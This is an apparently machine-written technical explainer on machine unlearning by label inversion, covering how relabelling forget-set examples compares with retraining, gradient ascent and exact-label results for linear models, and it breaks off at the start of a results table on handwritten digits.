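# Machine Unlearning by Label Inversion: Fine-Tuning on Changed Labels to Remove Training Examples

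## The task and the standard it is judged by

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that certain training examples no longer influence it. Label inversion is among the oldest and simplest ways to attempt this with a neural network. The operator gives the unwanted examples wrong labels, trains the network on them briefly, and then trains it on the remaining, correctly labelled data to restore its performance. The procedure takes little compute, and the network does stop giving its old answers. It is harder to show that the examples no longer influence the network, because it can learn to answer differently while keeping most of what it learned from them.

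Suppose a network has been trained on 50,000 small photographs to sort them into ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and ship, and its owner must now remove the influence of 5,000 of them. *Machine Unlearning using a Multi-GAN based Model* (Hatua, Nguyen and Sung, 2024) uses this split of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. The owner may have found wrong labels in an audit, or a contributor may have withdrawn permission, since Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Deleting the 5,000 files doesn't change the trained network, which can still leak information about the deleted photographs. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts bankruptcy risk. An attacker who can tell from the model's behaviour that someone's record was in the training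 data (a membership inference attack) may learn something about that person's finances, even if the record has been deleted.

### What a classifier takes from an image

A classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training needs a measure of how bad an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the image's label $y$. If the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, the loss is about 2.3.

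The logits depend on the network's weights, of which ResNet-18, the usual network in these experiments, has about 11 million. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training from scratch starts at random weights and repeats this step over small batches of images, often for a hundred or more passes through the data (epochs). Label inversion consists entirely of fine-tuning, which repeats the same step from weights that are already good, usually for only a few epochs and possibly on different data or labels.

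A trained network may label a training photograph of a cat correctly because it learned what cats look like from thousands of other photographs. It may instead have memorised this photograph, including its background and odd lighting, in which case the correct label depends on the photograph having been in the training data. The label alone does not show which reason applies. Most images involve some of both, and unlearning should remove only what the particular image contributed.

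### The retrained model

The 5,000 photographs are the forget set, $D_f$, and the other 45,000 are the retain set, $D_r$. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, with the same procedure as before. It is the standard for successful removal because the forget set played no part in its training, so anything it gets right about a forgotten photograph comes from other data. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) use faces as an example in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. Anyone can guess that a deleted portrait shows two eyes. Unlearning has to remove the additional information that nobody could have inferred from the retain set.

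Retraining for every deletion request is slow. de Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, compared retraining times with unlearning times for networks that had learned from partly mislabelled data. On CIFAR-100, which is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, retraining for 200 epochs took 15.10 minutes, and ten epochs of random relabelling took 1.15. On Food-101N, which has some 310,000 photographs of food, the times were 422 and 41 minutes, and the relabelled network's test accuracy was 1.09 percentage points below the retrained one's. Researchers choose small benchmarks partly because retraining on them is quick enough to provide a model for comparison. The owner of a large model who keeps receiving deletion requests can't retrain each time, and so has to run the unlearning method without the retrained model that would show whether it worked.

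Two families of methods try to reduce the computation that retraining requires. *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls them exact and approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning makes retraining faster, for instance by splitting the data among several sub-models so that a deletion affects only one of them. Approximate unlearning changes the existing model's weights, aiming for a model that nobody can distinguish from a retrained one. Label inversion is an approximate method and does not by itself guarantee that result.

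The retrained model is the standard for judging removal, but it can be less accurate than the original. In one of de Santana and Cordeiro's tests, 60% of the training images came from a foreign dataset and carried arbitrary labels. The network trained on everything reached 95.11% test accuracy, while the one retrained without the foreign images reached only 90.98%, apparently because even mislabelled images had helped the original network learn useful visual features.

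### Scattered examples, whole classes, parts of classes

How the retrained model classifies the forget set depends heavily on which examples are in it. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) compared different kinds of removal tasks on the same type of network, ResNet-18. In the table, forget accuracy is the share of examples in the forget set to which a model assigns their original labels.

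| What the request removes | Forget accuracy, original model | Forget accuracy, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| A whole class: rockets, in CIFAR-100 | 80.9% | 0% |
| Part of a class: rockets, within a broad class of vehicles | 79.3% | 10.7% |
| Part of a class: sea, within a broad class of outdoor scenes | 96.3% | 91.5% |
| Scattered examples: 100 random images from CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 94.1% |

When the forget set is a whole class, such as "rocket", the retrained model is trained without that label and never predicts it, so its forget accuracy is zero. Zero is the right target only in this case.

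Scattered examples are the opposite case, and the one closest to individual privacy. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) mentions patients who withdraw consent from a clinical study. When the forget set is random, the retrained model still has thousands of other cats to learn from. It has seen neither the forget set nor the test set, so its accuracy on the two should be similar. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) reports this result on CIFAR-10, with a random tenth of the training images as the forget set. The original network labelled all of the forget set correctly. The retrained one labelled 94.3% of it correctly, against 93.8% of the test images.

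At those rates, a perfectly unlearned classifier would still name about 4,700 of the 5,000 photographs in the opening request correctly. Fewer than 300 answers would change, though the classifier would also be less confident about many of the rest. A classifier that gets all 5,000 wrong has learned to avoid their labels, which makes the photographs stand out to anyone who looks. Relabelling tends to err in this direction, a failure called over-forgetting. In Foster and colleagues' test on 100 random images, relabelling reduced forget accuracy to 59%, compared with 94% for retraining.

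How far accuracy on the forget set should drop depends on how much the network had memorised. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, Mirlach and colleagues used a larger network, Swin-T. The original network classified nearly every forget-set image correctly, while the retrained one got only 61% right, again close to test accuracy. No fixed number can therefore serve as a target, but when the forget set is random, an owner who cannot retrain can use test accuracy as a rough guide.

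When a request removes part of a class, the correct forget accuracy can fall anywhere between the extremes, depending on what the rest of the class looks like. It is 11% for rockets, because the rest of the broad vehicle class consists of things like tractors and streetcars, and a network that has learned from those rarely recognises a rocket as one of them. It is 91% for pictures of the sea, because plenty of similar landscapes remain. Accuracy also stays high after removing a hundred ordinary images from a single class, since near-identical images remain. Golatkar and colleagues' retrained networks misclassified only 15% of such images in a set of celebrity faces and 19% in CIFAR-10.

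### Same answers, same representations, same weights

After unlearning, a model can resemble the retrained one in at least three senses. In the weakest sense, the two models give the same answers with the same probabilities, on the forget set and elsewhere. Forgetting that shows only in the model's outputs is called output forgetting.

Matching the retrained model's accuracy is an even weaker standard, and a trick that Golatkar and colleagues included for comparison shows that a network can meet it with very little change. To "forget" a whole CIFAR-10 class, they deleted the row of the last layer that produces that class's logit and left all earlier layers unchanged. The network then misclassified 100% of the forget set, as the retrained model did, and its test error was 21.0%, compared with 21.1% for the retrained model.

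The next meaning concerns representations. Just before its last layer, a network has turned an image $x$ into a vector of activations $\phi(x)$, its representation of the image, and the last layer computes the logits as $W^\top\phi(x)$. Different pairs of $W$ and $\phi$ can yield identical logits. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, proved that agreement of this kind is fragile. Take two networks with identical outputs on a set of images, and give the last layer of each a single gradient step on one labelled image $x_i$ from the set. The logits for another image $x$ then move by

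$$-\eta\,\big(\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)\big)\,g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits of $x_i$. Since the outputs agreed, $g_i$ is the same in both networks. The inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)$, which measures how similarly a network represents the two images, need not be. As long as no $g_i$ is zero, the two networks go on agreeing after every such step only if all these inner products match.

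For example, doubling every representation in a network and halving its last-layer weights leaves the answers exactly the same, but the next training step on the last layer moves the logits four times as far. This matters when somebody trains an unlearned model further, whether to adapt it to a new task or to bring the forgotten answers back. The proof also shows that representations should count as the same here if the similarities between images agree, even if the vectors differ, for example by a rotation.

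The strictest meaning is sameness of weights, and it needs some care, because training is random. Two runs on the same retain set end at different weights, so no single set of weights is the correct one. Golatkar and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions. Let $S$ be the unlearning procedure, applied to weights $w$ that come from training on all the data $D$, and let $S_0$ be some procedure that makes no use of the forget set, applied to weights from training on $D_r$. Removal is complete when

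$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\,\big\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big)=0$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical. If it is zero between the distributions of the final weights with and without the forget set in the training data, an attacker who has all the weights and can compute anything from them cannot do better than chance at telling whether the forget set was used. Setting every weight to a constant would also meet this condition, so a useful method must also preserve the model's accuracy on the retain set.

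If two models' weights match in this sense, their representations and answers also match, at least in distribution, but matching answers don't guarantee matching weights or representations. Which kind of match an owner needs depends on the reason for the request. De Santana and Cordeiro wanted to undo the harm of bad labels, so they judged methods by test accuracy and running time and did not consider membership inference, which seems reasonable for that purpose. Good answers would not be enough for a hospital that publishes its model's weights after a patient has withdrawn.

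### Where label inversion comes from

Random relabelling first appeared in the deep-network literature as a baseline. Golatkar and colleagues compared four simple baselines with their own method, which adds noise to the weights. For one baseline, they gave the forget-set images random labels and fine-tuned on the whole dataset, and they concluded that this removed very little information from the network. A year later, Graves and colleagues proposed relabelling as a method in its own right, using randomly chosen incorrect labels and a small number of training passes. They reported that it defeated the attacks they tried.

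The terminology of Graves and colleagues has caused confusion. They call relabelling "Unlearning" and reserve "Amnesiac Unlearning" for a different method, in which the owner records during training how much each batch changed the weights, and later subtracts the changes from every batch that contained a forget-set example. Unlike relabelling, this requires planning before training and a great deal of storage. But their paper's title includes "Amnesiac", and Foster and colleagues explicitly use that word for the relabelling method. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) also uses "Amnesiac" in its result tables for a method that assigns incorrect labels, and de Santana and Cordeiro write that random labelling "follows the Amnesiac paradigm". In a results table, "Amnesiac" is best read as relabelling unless the text indicates otherwise.

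The method also goes by other names. The benchmark *Deep Unlearn* (2024) uses "Successive Random Labels" for a version that draws new labels at every epoch, and *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) uses "Random Labeling", which it credits to Golatkar and colleagues. The versions also differ slightly in which labels they allow. Some exclude the true label, while others draw from all the classes, so with ten classes about one image in ten keeps its true label by chance.

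The term "inverted" labels comes from Hatua and colleagues and covers any replacement of the true label with another, whether random or by a fixed rule. They subtracted the class number from 9, so class 0 became class 9 and class 3 became class 6. They argued that the network has to change its weights to produce the new labels, and that this change "removes the influence of the forget samples". The weights do have to change, but this does not show that the influence is gone, because weights can move a long way without moving towards those of the retrained model.

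## What one relabelled example does to the weights

A short calculation for a single image gives the size and direction of the change that a new label makes to a network.

### The push on the logits

Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$L=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k$. The first term adds $-1$ for the labelled class and nothing for the others. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore

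$$g=p-e_y$$

where $e_y$ is the one-hot vector of the label, with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 everywhere else. A gradient step moves the logits against $g$. It raises the logit of the labelled class in proportion to the probability that class still lacks, and lowers each other logit in proportion to the probability that class has.

The more probability the network assigns to the original label, the longer $g$ is after the label is changed. Suppose there are three classes, and the network has memorised an image as class 1, with $p=(0.98,\,0.01,\,0.01)$. For the original label, $g=(-0.02,\,0.01,\,0.01)$, which has length 0.024. If the operator changes the label to class 2, then $g=(0.98,\,-0.99,\,0.01)$, which has length 1.39 and is about 57 times as long.

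If training could move the logits directly, with a learning rate of 1, one step towards class 2 would take $p_1$ from 0.98 to 0.91. Gradient ascent, the main rival method, keeps the original label and steps the opposite way, so that the loss on that label rises. Because its step is only as large as the original gradient, it would lower $p_1$ only to 0.979. According to *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a primary reason ascent underperforms is that well-memorised data leave almost no gradient to reverse once training has finished.

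The strong start also depends on the loss function. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which studies language models that fill in masked words, compares two losses that pull a model's probabilities towards a fixed target. With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on each logit is the gap between the model's probability and the target's. Reverse KL divergence weights each class by the model's own probability, and its gradient nearly vanishes when the model has memorised the answer. In the three-class example, with a target of one third per class, the gradient has length 0.79 for cross-entropy and 0.11 for reverse KL.

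### Relabelling and ascent over many steps

The two methods behave differently over repeated unit steps. The table gives the probability of the original class and the length of the gradient at each point.

| Steps taken | Relabelling: $p_1$ | Relabelling: gradient | Ascent: $p_1$ | Ascent: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1.30 | 0.979 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.978 | 0.027 |
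| 10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.972 | 0.034 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.21 |

Relabelling changes the network's answer at the third step. After that, its updates shrink as the network learns the new label, as in ordinary training. Gradient ascent has little effect for thirty steps and changes the answer at the 38th. By the fortieth step, both methods have reduced $p_1$ to about 0.01, but the updates from relabelling are close to zero, while those from ascent are close to their maximum size.

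Ascent has no natural stopping point because the loss on the original label has no upper limit. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, proved that when ascent drives this loss towards infinity, the logits grow without limit, and so do either the weights or the gradients of the last layer. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that when ascent was used on a language model, forgetting improved briefly, then the model's general usefulness fell to zero and it produced gibberish. The paper calls this "catastrophic collapse" and explains that each step can move the output by a constant amount, so the divergence can be linear in the number of steps. An operator who uses ascent therefore has to stop it at the right time, and in the example above there are only two or three steps in which to do so.

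Relabelling is easier to control, but its stopping point is arbitrary. Fine-tuning converges when the network confidently predicts the new label, which a network retrained without the example would rarely do.

A third option is to continue training on the retain set alone, in the hope that the network forgets what it no longer sees. The forgotten image then contributes no gradient, and the retained images contribute very little because the network already fits them. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, analysed linear regression with more weights than examples, where the original model fits all of its data exactly. Fine-tuning on the retain set then changes nothing, and the loss on the forget set stays at zero. They found a similar but less exact result when the forget set was a whole class of CIFAR-10. The fine-tuned network still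 classified about 92% of that class correctly, while the retrained network classified none of it correctly. The weights of real networks do drift during fine-tuning, so some forgetting is possible, but nothing in the training targets the forget set.

### Fresh labels and fixed labels

So far the image has kept a single new label. The operator can also draw a fresh one at every pass, which is how *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the method, with labels "randomly flipped in each epoch". The effect of this is easy to work out, because cross-entropy is linear in the label. The average of the losses on several labels equals the loss on their average, an identity that Di and colleagues use for labels that are deliberately blurred across classes. If there are $K$ classes and every wrong one is equally likely, the average gradient is

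$$\mathbb{E}[g]=p-q,\qquad q_y=0,\quad q_k=\tfrac{1}{K-1}\ \text{for } k\neq y$$

In the three-class example, $q=(0,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ and the average push is $(-0.98,\,0.49,\,0.49)$. On average, then, fresh wrong labels act like one soft target spread over the wrong classes. But even once $p$ has reached $q$, a draw of class 2 pushes one way and a draw of class 3 the other, so the network jitters around the target by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

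*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* says that relabelling aims at random guessing. This is exact if the random label can be the true one, since the average target is then $1/K$ for every class. If the true label is excluded, its target is zero, which is worse than guessing. A retrained network does far better than either on scattered examples, as the 94% forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analysed the simplest case, a two-class linear classifier trained only on the forget set, with each label chosen by a coin flip. In expectation, its logits drift to zero, even for retained examples, so in the long run it favours neither class on any example.

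If a photograph of a cat instead carries the same wrong label, "ship", at every pass, the network has a new fact to memorise. No general feature of cats or ships supports that label, so the network can fit it only by using whatever distinguishes this photograph from the retained cats, such as its background or odd lighting. Unlearning was supposed to remove those details, but the network still relies on them and now uses them to label the photograph "ship".

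In practice, giving each example one fixed random label can work much like drawing a fresh label on every pass. Suppose a few hundred cat images to be forgotten each get one random label, and training lasts only a few passes. The network first responds to the features the cats share. Because their labels disagree, the weight updates for those features largely average out, much as they would with fresh labels. The network takes longer to memorise each image's own wrong label.

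### How the damage reaches other images

Real training moves weights, and images share weights. The last layer computes the logits as $W^\top h$, where $h=\phi(x)$ is the image's representation. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $h\,g^\top$, so the entry that links feature $i$ to class $k$ changes in proportion to $h_i g_k$:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,h\,g^\top$$

Another image with representation $h'$ passes through the same matrix, and its logits shift by

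$$-\eta\,(h\cdot h')\,g$$

The expression that Dolgova and colleagues used to compare two networks applies here to two images in one network. Training on the first image changes the network's output for the second in the same direction, scaled by how similarly the network represents the two images.

Let $h$ and $h'$ have length 1 and let $\eta=1$, so the forgotten image follows the relabelling column of the table above. Suppose a retained image, also of class 1 and with its label unchanged, has $h\cdot h'=0.8$ and starts at $p'=(0.90,\,0.08,\,0.02)$.

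| Relabelling steps on the forgotten image | $p_1$, forgotten image | $p_1$, retained neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

The neighbour's predicted label changes at the second step, before the forgotten image's does. Its logits move only 80% as far, but the network was less certain about it to begin with, so a smaller change was enough. The updates barely affect an image that the network represents very differently. If $h\cdot h'=0.1$ and the network gives the correct third class a probability of 0.90, the first step lowers this to 0.89.

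The calculation holds the representations still, whereas in a real network all the layers move. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the general version. After one small step on an image $x$, the log-probabilities of another image $x'$ change by approximately

$$-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the prediction gap $p-e_y$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. $\mathcal{K}$ replaces $h\cdot h'$ and measures how much the two images' logits depend on the same weights across all layers. In Ren's tests on handwritten digits, $\mathcal{K}$ stayed relatively stable during training, which makes it less risky to extend a one-step argument over several steps. The last layers are also a sensible place to start, because Habbati, Merlo and colleagues found about 92% of the squared forget-set gradient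 in the late layers on CIFAR-10 (*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, 2026).

Gradient ascent also harms retained points through their overlap with the forgotten ones. For linear regression, Dolgova and Stich proved that ascent on one deleted point raises the expected squared error on a retained point in proportion to the square of the two points' inner product, apart from a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. For random relabelling in a two-class linear classifier, the effect on a retained point depends on how much of its representation can be written as a linear combination of the forgotten points' representations.

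They then looked for the effect in real networks. After they made a network forget the digit 9, the digits it represented most like a 9 lost the most accuracy, under ascent and relabelling alike. In a second experiment they deleted half of the "couch" images from CIFAR-100 and tested the network on the couches that remained in the retain set:

| Method | Accuracy, all retained images | Accuracy, retained couches |
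|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set alone | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| Random relabelling | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% |

Ascent looks almost harmless in the first column because the remaining couches make up about half a percent of the retain set, so their errors barely affect the average. Relabelling's collateral damage shows in its accuracy on the remaining couches, which was seven points lower than fine-tuning's. Its general loss of about five points is not evidence of such damage, since plain fine-tuning lost slightly more. Relabelling also failed to forget the deleted couches sufficiently, as the network still recognised 73% of them, compared with 47% for the retrained network.

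### What the recovery step repairs

The same formula explains how the recovery step works. After three relabelling steps, the network in the example assigns a probability of only 0.15 to the neighbour's own label. The neighbour's gradient, which was small before unlearning began, now has length 1.19, so training on the retain set makes a much larger correction than it would have at the start. Hatua and colleagues put the recovery step second in every epoch because they expected performance to drop while the network learned the inverted labels.

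But a recovery step on the neighbour also affects the forgotten image. One such step raises the neighbour's probability for class 1 from 0.15 to 0.48. Through the factor of 0.8, it also raises the forgotten image's probability from 0.34 to 0.65, and the network again gives that image its original label. This is partly desirable, because a retrained network would also recognise a forgotten cat by its resemblance to the retained ones, and the recovery step supplies that kind of evidence. The relabelling and recovery steps therefore push the prediction on a forgotten image in opposite directions, and the final answer depends partly on the number of steps and the learning rates.

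Training on correctly labelled retained examples can leave some of the damage from relabelling unrepaired, even if it continues indefinitely. Dolgova and Stich combined random relabelling with correct-label training on the entire retain set, again for a linear classifier, this time with at least as many features as examples and a vanishing amount of weight decay. In the long run, the model's predictions on all retained training examples returned to those of the retrained model, but its prediction on a new image near the forget set may not. If part of that image's representation lies along directions that only the forgotten images occupy, the retained examples cannot correct that part's effect on the prediction, which the wrong labels continue to determine.

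### Overwriting the answer and undoing the learning

Hatua and colleagues conclude that, because the labels of the forgotten images have changed, their effects on the weights "will be canceled/removed". Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, asked when adding one training example makes up for deleting another. To a first approximation, it does so if the two gradients are equal and opposite. The memorised image has the gradient $(-0.02,\,0.01,\,0.01)$ on its logits, so a cancelling example would need $(0.02,\,-0.01,\,-0.01)$. The label "class 2" gives $(0.98,\,-0.99,\,0.01)$, which points about 30 degrees away from that and is 57 times too long. A smaller learning rate can correct the length but not the direction. Fresh random labels give the right direction on average in this example, because the two wrong classes are equally likely,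 but in general they don't.

The update to the last layer, $-\eta\,h\,g^\top$, depends on the image's present representation, its present probabilities and the new label, but not on how the network came to have them. If a second network had never trained on this photograph but had reached the same $h$ and $p$ by learning from other cats, relabelling would change its last layer in exactly the same way, although it would have nothing to undo. The update therefore cannot reverse what the first network learned from the photograph. That learning happened over many steps, beginning when $p$ was near one third for each class and the push towards the correct label had a length of about 0.82. Those steps also shaped the early layers and altered the starting point for every later step on every other image.

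Training only the last layer on the relabelled forget set would change the model's answers but leave every representation unchanged, much like Golatkar and colleagues' trick of deleting one row of that layer. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so it may remove more, but the new answer alone is not evidence that it has.

The results that Hatua and colleagues report cannot establish whether changed labels remove an example's influence, because they include no retrained model. They measured accuracy and ran a membership inference attack that compares losses on the forget set with losses on the test set, where a score of 0.50 means the attacker is guessing. The original network scored about 0.58. Inverted labels lowered the score to 0.53, and adding synthetic images from a generative model lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.51. But fine-tuning on the retain set alone, with no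 changed labels, also scored between 0.50 and 0.51. If the changed labels were responsible for removing the influence, this baseline should have done worse than inverted labels, but it did better.

Liu and colleagues compared random relabelling with retraining after deleting a random 5% of the training data, and the result depended heavily on the network. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the success rate of a membership inference attack on the forget set differed by about 65 percentage points between the relabelled and retrained networks. For LeNet5, a much smaller network, the difference was about 3 points. They also had a ResNet-18 unlearn a single CIFAR-10 photograph and mapped which parts of the picture the network responded to. After retraining, the map had shifted slightly downward. After random relabelling, it was clearly different from the retrained network's map, as one would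 expect if the method had imposed a new answer.

Dolgova and colleagues constructed a case in which relabelling provably fails to produce the network that retraining would. Each of their examples contains two cues. The first is a single number that always predicts the label. The second is a pair of numbers whose product agrees with the label throughout the retain set and contradicts it throughout the forget set, with the sizes chosen so that the two groups cancel out. A small network trained on all the data learns only the first cue. Without the forget set, the second cue becomes reliable, and in the retrained network it eventually becomes much stronger than the first. Unlearning would therefore have to teach the network to favour the second cue, which random relabelling fails to do, with or without training on the retain set. If $\varepsilon$ is the forget set's share of the data, the strength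 of the first cue relative to the second settles at $(1-\varepsilon)/2\varepsilon$, which is about 50 when the forget set is 1% of the data. Under retraining, the ratio falls to zero. Gradient ascent does reach the retrained network's balance in the same model, but it can need almost as many steps as retraining from scratch. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often real data behave like this.

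## When a changed label removes an example's influence exactly

In some simple models, fine-tuning on one particular label removes an example's influence exactly, giving the same weights as retraining without the example. These models show which label that is and how far off an ordinary wrong label will be.

### A model that predicts a single number

Suppose a model ignores its input and always predicts the average of its training labels. The retain set has ten examples, eight labelled +1 and two labelled −1, which average 0.6. The forget example is labelled +1, so the original model, trained on all eleven, predicts 7/11. The retrained model predicts 0.6.

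| Label on the forget example | Model's prediction | Difference from the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (original) | 7/11 ≈ 0.636 | +0.036 |
| −1 (flipped) | 5/11 ≈ 0.455 | −0.145 |
| 0.6 | 6.6/11 = 0.6 | 0 |

Flipping the label lowers the prediction by 0.182, about five times the 0.036 it should fall. This leaves the model about four times as far from the retrained one as it was before. The flip overshoots because the example still counts towards the average, now with the opposite label, when deletion should remove it from the average entirely.

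The label 0.6 works because adding a number equal to the average doesn't change the average. This label is also the retrained model's prediction for the forget example, and using that prediction as the new label works for any linear regression. The retrained weights have the smallest possible squared error on the retain set. They also have zero error on the relabeled forget example, so they have the smallest possible error on all the data together. If no other weights do equally well, training on all the data ends at the retrained weights.

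In an ordinary linear regression, the owner can find this label without retraining. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that one fit to all the data is enough to calculate the result of leaving out each example in turn. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) gives an exact formula for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat y_{-i} = y_i-\frac{e_i}{1-g_i}$$

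Here $\hat y_{-i}$ is the prediction for example $i$ from a model trained without it, and the error $e_i$ is the example's label minus the original model's prediction. The leverage $g_i$ is how much the original model's prediction for the example would rise if its label rose by 1. In the averaging model, $e_i=4/11$ and $g_i=1/11$, so the formula gives $1-0.4=0.6$.

The formula is undefined when a model is over-parameterised, with enough weights to fit every training label exactly. The error is then 0 and the leverage 1, so the fraction becomes 0/0. Infinitely many sets of weights, including the original ones, fit the retain set perfectly, as in Ding and colleagues' analysis of fine-tuning. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* points out that a good fit to the retain set therefore can't define successful unlearning. Large neural networks usually fit their training data exactly,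 so a result for them has to cover this case.

### The exact label in an over-parameterised linear model

Yang, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *MUSO* that changing labels can remove an example's influence exactly from a linear model. In their setup, a fixed function turns each image $x$ into a feature vector $z(x)$ with more entries than there are training examples. The model predicts $z(x)^\top w$, and training changes only $w$.

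The theorem assumes squared-error loss and stochastic gradient descent that runs until the model fits every label. Infinitely many sets of weights fit every label, and earlier work showed that gradient descent reaches the set closest to its starting point. The proof uses this result. The original and retrained models start from the same initial weights, $w_{\text{init}}$. Unlearning starts from the original model's trained weights, $w_p$, and trains on both the correctly labelled retain set and the relabelled forget set.

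Call the retrained weights $w_r$ and the unlearned weights $w_u$. Let $y$ be the original labels of the forget set, $\tilde y$ the new labels, and $\hat y$ the retrained model's predictions for the same examples. In this notation, Lemma 3 of the paper becomes

$$w_r-w_p=C(\hat y-y),\qquad w_p-w_u=C(y-\tilde y)$$

where the matrix $C$ depends on the images' features but not on any labels. Adding the two equations gives Theorem 4:

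$$w_r-w_u=C(\hat y-\tilde y)$$

The gap is zero when $\tilde y=\hat y$ (Corollary 5). As in the averaging model, the label that removes the example's influence exactly is the retrained model's prediction.

With only one forget example, $C$ is a single direction in weight space. It is the part of the example's features that no combination of the retained examples' features can reproduce. Everything the original model learned from this example alone lies along that direction, and the label determines the weights' final position along it.

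If several examples are to be removed, the labels must come from a model trained on none of them. Suppose the forget set contains two nearly identical photographs. A model trained without just one of them still recognises it because it was trained on the other, so its prediction would be the wrong label to use.

Corollary 5 gives the labels as

$$\tilde y=Z_u^\top\big(w_{\text{init}}+\Pi_r(w_p-w_{\text{init}})\big)$$

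The columns of $Z_u$ are the feature vectors of the forget set, and $\Pi_r$ keeps only the part of a vector that combinations of the retained examples' features can produce. Yang and colleagues stress that relabelling requires no explicit knowledge of the retrained model, but the expression in brackets equals $w_r$, so anyone who can evaluate it already has the retrained weights and could use them directly. For linear models, the theorem explains what relabelling does but doesn't provide a way to avoid retraining.

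In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) delete images without changing any labels. They fix the features in advance and fit the last layer by ridge regression, which depends on the data only through two sums. To delete an image, they subtract its contribution from both sums and solve again. The result matched retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 deletion requests.

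The theorem also has a consequence for the method in *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, which blends each forgotten image with a retained one and trains on the blend with the retained image's label. Yang and colleagues show that if the images are blended in feature space, the proportions don't affect the final weights. The model already has to give the retained image its own label, so it can fit the blend only by giving the forgotten image that label too.

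### How far a flipped label overshoots

Yang and colleagues do not calculate how wrong an ordinary changed label is, but the answer follows from their theorem. Take one forget example with the original label +1, and let $q$ be the retrained model's prediction for it. If the example carries the label $t$, training ends at the weights $w_r+(t-q)\,C$. The original weights are therefore $(1-q)\,C$ away from the retrained ones. Changing the label from +1 to −1 moves them by $2C$, which is

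$$\frac{2}{1-q}$$

times as far as deletion would.

| Retrained prediction $q$ | Move after flipping, relative to the correct move | Final distance from the retrained weights, relative to the original distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 |

Flipping the label removes an example's influence exactly only when $q=-1$. The retrained model then gives the opposite answer with full confidence, so the original answer came entirely from memorisation. When $q$ is above zero, flipping leaves the weights farther from the retrained ones than doing nothing. If the forget set is random, $q$ is usually above zero, because the retrained model classifies most of the set correctly.

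With more than two classes, the exact label is a vector of outputs. Fresh random labels average out to a target spread evenly over the wrong classes, which is correct only if the retrained model would assign zero probability to the original class and equal probability to each of the others.

Stopping early can limit the overshoot, but the right time to stop depends on $q$, which the owner doesn't know. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg et al., 2024) calls this the "missing targets" problem and describes it for gradient ascent, where the loss on each forgotten example should rise only to its level in the retrained model. The best stopping time can differ between examples, so a single run undershoots on some and overshoots on others.

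### A test on handwritten digits

Yang and colleagues tested their theorem on 600 MNIST images of handwritten 3s and 7s, using 5,000 random features. They compared their computed labels with random relabelling that excludes the original class, which always flips the label when there are only two digits. The weight distance in the table is the squared distance from the retrained weights, divided by the number of weights.

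| Removed | Forget accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: flipped | Forget accuracy: computed | Weight distance: original | Weight distance: flipped | Weight distance: computed |
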